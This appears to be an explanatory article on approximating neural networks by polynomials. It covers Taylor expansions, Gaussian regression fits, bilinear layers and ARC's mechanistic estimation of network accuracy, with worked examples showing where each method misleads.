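A Taylor series approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by a polynomial, whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives at that point. For softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU with the formula ln(1 + eᶻ), the series around zero begins

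ln(1 + eᶻ) ≈ 0.693 + z/2 + z²/8 − z⁴/192

If every neuron in a hidden layer applies such a function g, we can replace g with its series, multiply out the powers of wx + b, and collect the terms. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, derived the general result for one hidden layer and any number of inputs. With a single input, the coefficient of xᵗ is

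βₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₙ g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) wⱼᵗ bⱼⁿ⁻ᵗ / (t! (n − t)!)

Here g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) is the nth derivative of g at zero, and n runs from t to the order at which we cut off the series. The output bias adds to the constant term.

If a network has two softplus neurons with input weights 1 and −1, no hidden biases, and output weights of 4, the z/2 terms in the expansion cancel and the z²/8 terms add up to x². With an output bias of −5.55 to remove the constant, the network computes x² − x⁴/24 + …, which is within 0.04 of x² everywhere on [−1, 1]. In this case the expansion helps explain the mechanism, because the parabola comes from the curvature of softplus at zero. With ReLU neurons, the same input and output weights would give 4|x|.

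Morala and colleagues tested the formula on softplus, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the sigmoid, but not on ReLU. They generated data from random quadratics in three variables, trained networks with four or ten hidden neurons, and compared each network's predictions with those of its polynomial. They did this 500 times for each setting. Softplus networks gave the closest match and tanh networks the worst.

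The match was good only when the neurons' inputs stayed close to zero. The Taylor series for tanh converges only for |z| below π/2, or about 1.57. The terms up to z⁷ give 0.746 at z = 1, where the true value is 0.762, but −3.31 at z = 2, where the true value is 0.964. Outside the range of convergence, adding terms makes the error grow faster. Morala and colleagues found that higher orders slightly reduced the average error but made the results much more variable.

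They also checked whether the polynomial recovered from the weights was the one that had generated the data. They trained four softplus networks from different random starts on the same data, which came from a quadratic in two variables. All four networks predicted the data acceptably, but the coefficients of their polynomials differed from one another and were far from the true ones. Ordinary polynomial regression on the same data came much closer. The four polynomials behaved similarly within the range of the data, but further out they were completely different from one another and from the original.

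The experiment doesn't show whether the conversion was inaccurate or the four networks computed different functions outside the data. If the networks did differ, four different polynomials would be the right answer. As with x² and the bent line, a tester has to decide whether the ground truth is the function that produced the data or the one the network learned.

### NN2Poly

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to deeper networks. The extended method turns each neuron of the first hidden layer into a polynomial. A weighted sum of polynomials is also a polynomial, so the method can substitute it into the Taylor series of each neuron in the next layer, and repeat this layer by layer up to the output.

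The degree multiplies at every layer, so using a third-order series in each of four hidden layers gives a final polynomial of degree 81, which is far too high for a network that learned a quadratic. NN2Poly therefore discards terms above a chosen degree, usually 2 or 3. Even then, a cubic in 54 variables has 29,260 terms.

Errors would also build up if the neurons' inputs strayed from zero. To prevent this, Morala and colleagues train the network under the constraint that the absolute values of each hidden neuron's input weights, including its bias, add up to 1. If all the inputs lie between −1 and 1, so does their weighted sum. Tanh keeps its output in the same range, so the same is true for the next layer.

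Their clearest test used data from a known polynomial,

4X₁ − 3X₂X₃

with a little noise added. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons. With the constraint, the recovered polynomial's predictions closely matched the network's, and without it they did not. They then trained ten constrained networks and averaged the coefficients. The two largest belonged to X₂X₃ and X₁, the terms in the true formula, and the rest were small.

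The method succeeded in identifying the terms. The result is weaker evidence that it recovers the numbers 4 and −3, because the researchers rescaled the data before training and compared the coefficients only in the rescaled units. They also trained the networks under constraints that suit the method, which slowed learning. In a larger set of tests, on networks with one to seven hidden layers, only the tanh networks learned the data well. The polynomials for the softplus and sigmoid networks had even lower errors, but this may only be because networks that have learned little are easy to approximate.

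A higher-degree polynomial doesn't necessarily match the network better. On a dataset of forest types, a linear formula chose the same type as the network for 99.3% of test cases, and a cubic did so for 95.3%.

### Why a corner defeats the Taylor series

These methods expand around zero, where ReLU has no derivative. Moving the expansion point doesn't help, because ReLU is linear on either side of zero and its series stops after the linear term. For the four-neuron x² network, the series around x = ¼ is x/2 and the series around x = ¾ is 3x/2 − ½. Each matches the network exactly near its expansion point, but neither contains an x² term.

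We could smooth the corner first, by replacing ReLU(z) with ln(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k, which gets closer to ReLU as k grows. The two-neuron |x| network then expands to

1.39/k + (k/4)x² + …

The coefficient of x² is 0.25 with k = 1 and 2.5 with k = 10, so it depends on how much we chose to smooth the corner. A larger k imitates ReLU more closely but narrows the range on which the series converges (|x| < π/k). Morala and colleagues left piecewise activation functions to future work and suggested approximating them with piecewise polynomials.

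### The best polynomial on average

One can instead choose a polynomial for its fit over a whole distribution of inputs, which doesn't require a derivative at the corner. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) do this for networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. They are partly motivated by the worry that SAEs may learn features of the data instead of the model. Among distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian adds the fewest assumptions about the data.

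For a linear approximation βᵀx + α to the network f, the formulas are those of ordinary regression:

β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]

α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x]

Normally these averages would come from samples. Belrose and Rigg calculate them exactly from the weights, using the fact that a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. For a ReLU neuron with input y = wx + b, a result called Stein's lemma gives

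Cov[ReLU(y), x] = Cov[y, x] · P(y > 0)

For a single input variable with variance 1, each neuron's contribution to the slope β is therefore vw times the share of inputs on which the neuron is active.

For a quadratic approximation, they treat every square and every product of two inputs as an extra input and run the same regression. The averages are harder to calculate, but the answer is simple for one input with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient of x² is

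½ Σⱼ vⱼ|wⱼ| φ(bⱼ/wⱼ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal bell curve. Since v|w| is the change in slope at a neuron's corner, this is half the total bending of the line, with each corner weighted by how common inputs are near it. The same coefficient comes from the Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. As Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, note, cutting that series short gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error.

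Belrose and Rigg report that quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in a ReLU network's outputs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by gradient descent, because calculating the fit purely from the formula would need a matrix with almost 10¹¹ entries for these 784-pixel images.

The linear approximation also identified parts of the input that the original network depends on. Removing the approximation's four most important directions from every image lowered the original network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten directions, out of 784 input dimensions, lowered it to chance, although people could still read the digits.

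### A parabola from a network that computes |x|

A method that looks for the best quadratic will return one even if the network doesn't compute a quadratic. The result can be misleading, as it is for the two-neuron network that computes |x|.

Let x be standard normal. Both corners are at zero and each changes the slope by 1, so the coefficient of x² is ½ × 2 × φ(0) = 0.399. The average of |x| is 0.798 and the average of x² is 1, so the constant is 0.798 − 0.399 = 0.399. The best quadratic is therefore

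|x| ≈ 0.40 + 0.40x²

The variance of |x| is 1 − 2/π, and the quadratic explains 1/π, so its R² is (1/π)/(1 − 2/π) = 1/(π − 2), or 0.88. But the formula gives 0.40 at x = 0, where the network outputs 0, and 3.99 at x = 3, where the network outputs 3. Someone who saw only the formula and its R² might wrongly conclude that the network squares its input.

R² barely distinguishes this network from one built to approximate x². For the four-neuron network, the same calculation gives 0.24 + 0.55x², with an R² of 0.93.

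Changing the assumed spread of the inputs is more informative. If the network really computed x², the coefficient would be 1 for any spread.

| Standard deviation of x | Coefficient of x², \|x\| network | R² | Coefficient of x², four-neuron network | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

For the |x| network, the x² coefficient is 0.40 divided by the standard deviation of the inputs, so changing their spread can produce any positive value. At a standard deviation of 0.4, the method returns 0.16 + 1.00x², although the network's graph is just two straight lines. The four-neuron network's coefficient is close to 1 when most inputs fall within [−1, 1] and are spread across all three corners. At a standard deviation of 1, almost a third of the inputs fall outside that range, where the network's output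 continues in a straight line.

Raising the degree is another check. Allowing terms up to x⁴ changes the |x| network's formula to 0.30 + 0.60x² − 0.03x⁴ and raises R² to 0.95. The coefficient of x² rises by half, and at x = 5 the new formula gives −5.5. If the network computed a true quadratic, the original coefficients would stay the same and the added ones would be zero. Morala and colleagues saw roughly this in their Taylor polynomials, where terms of higher degree than the data tended to shrink towards zero.

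### Layers that are exactly quadratic

Networks with bilinear layers can compute polynomials. Each neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, (w · x)(v · x), instead of applying a ReLU. With a single input and w = v = 1, the neuron computes x² exactly for every x.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to read polynomials from the weights without approximation or any assumption about the inputs. If neuron a has output weight pₐ, and there are no biases, the output is

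xᵀQx, with Q = Σₐ pₐwₐvₐᵀ

Only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, and it splits into perpendicular directions qᵢ with strengths λᵢ, called eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ · x)²

Pearce and colleagues tested this on a public puzzle set by Stephen Casper, in which solvers had to find the hidden rule behind an image classifier's labels. The label was "true" if an image resembled either a target picture of the digit 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network on the task. It had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, and the others were at most 0.04 in size. The matching eigenvector looked like the target picture and could do the task alone. A single direction is enough for both cases because the target gives a large positive value of q · x, its negative gives a large negative one, and squaring makes both large and positive.

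The eigenvector came from the weights alone, whereas people who had solved the original puzzle needed the dataset and a hint. But the method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network, so it was applied to a replacement with bilinear layers, which are easier to analyse. In language models, Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers did as well as ordinary ones for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. In deep models, though, a researcher still needs to know which output directions to analyse, and Pearce and colleagues took those from SAEs.

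Even an exact polynomial leaves the mechanism open. Here are two bilinear networks that multiply x by y:

- one neuron, which computes x · y
- two neurons, which compute ((x + y)/2)² and ((x − y)/2)², with output weights 1 and −1

Both networks have the same symmetric Q, so they have the same eigenvectors, along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two-neuron network uses those directions, but the one-neuron network uses x and y separately. At x = 3 and y = 1, both output 3. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the output to 0 in the one-neuron network and to −1 in the two-neuron network, a difference that can't be predicted from the polynomial. Adding up the neurons' contributions gives the function but loses the information about what each neuron contributed. The Taylor and Gaussian methods add up contributions in the same way.

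### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

A formula with a high R² can still be wrong about the network, so researchers need a more demanding score. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. ARC compares its squared error with that of random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts the correct answers, using the same amount of computation for both.

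The quadratic for |x| exactly predicts the network's average output on standard normal inputs, because regression always matches the average, but it is much less accurate for rare events. The network's output exceeds 4 on about one in 16,000 inputs, while the quadratic's output exceeds 4 on about one in 380.

AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. In the family that ARC has studied most, a ReLU network reads a list of numbers one at a time, updates its hidden neurons after each, and is trained to output the position of the second-largest number.

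| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and only has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores is linear on each of six regions, with the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. In four of the regions, comparing a₀ with a₁ shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, perfect accuracy requires a₀ and a₁ to be equal, but they agree only to about 1 part in 2,000. The error rate calculated from this mismatch is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

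ARC's analysis also led to a hand-built version that is always right. Its hidden neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), the two neurons of the |x| network applied to x₁ − x₀. The outputs subtract one from the other to get the difference, whose sign shows which number is smaller. Adding them would give only the size of the difference.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which adds up in bits how much information an explanation takes from the particular weights and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. For the smallest network the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for the comparisons, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers this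 plausibly low enough. Checking every region would not be a good explanation of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

Someone can know that the 432-parameter network finds the second-largest number in a list without understanding the network. That description implies 100% accuracy and doesn't account for the 4.7% of lists on which the network fails. ARC worked out approximately what five of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others track the maximum excluding some other number. These ideas were enough to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, and ARC could not use its partial understanding to produce a competitive estimate of accuracy.

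ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues predict the average output of a wide ReLU network for Gaussian inputs without running it on any. They carry an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer, using Hermite expansions to work out how the ReLUs change it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beats sampling over a wide range of compute budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes random networks as the base case of something like a proof by induction. Hilton expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

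Even in the base case, the methods break down as networks get deeper, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which opened a contest to improve these estimates. The contest's second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

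This work is motivated by a conjecture that *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) calls the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any computation on random inputs, some mechanistic estimate of the average output does at least as well as sampling. ARC had hoped for a stronger version, in which a mechanistic estimate always does strictly better. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that this version is false, with a counterexample and disproof found by an internal OpenAI model. They also report mechanistic estimates that do strictly better than sampling on several specific problems, including estimating what fraction of possible inputs satisfy a random Boolean formula. The original principle remains open.
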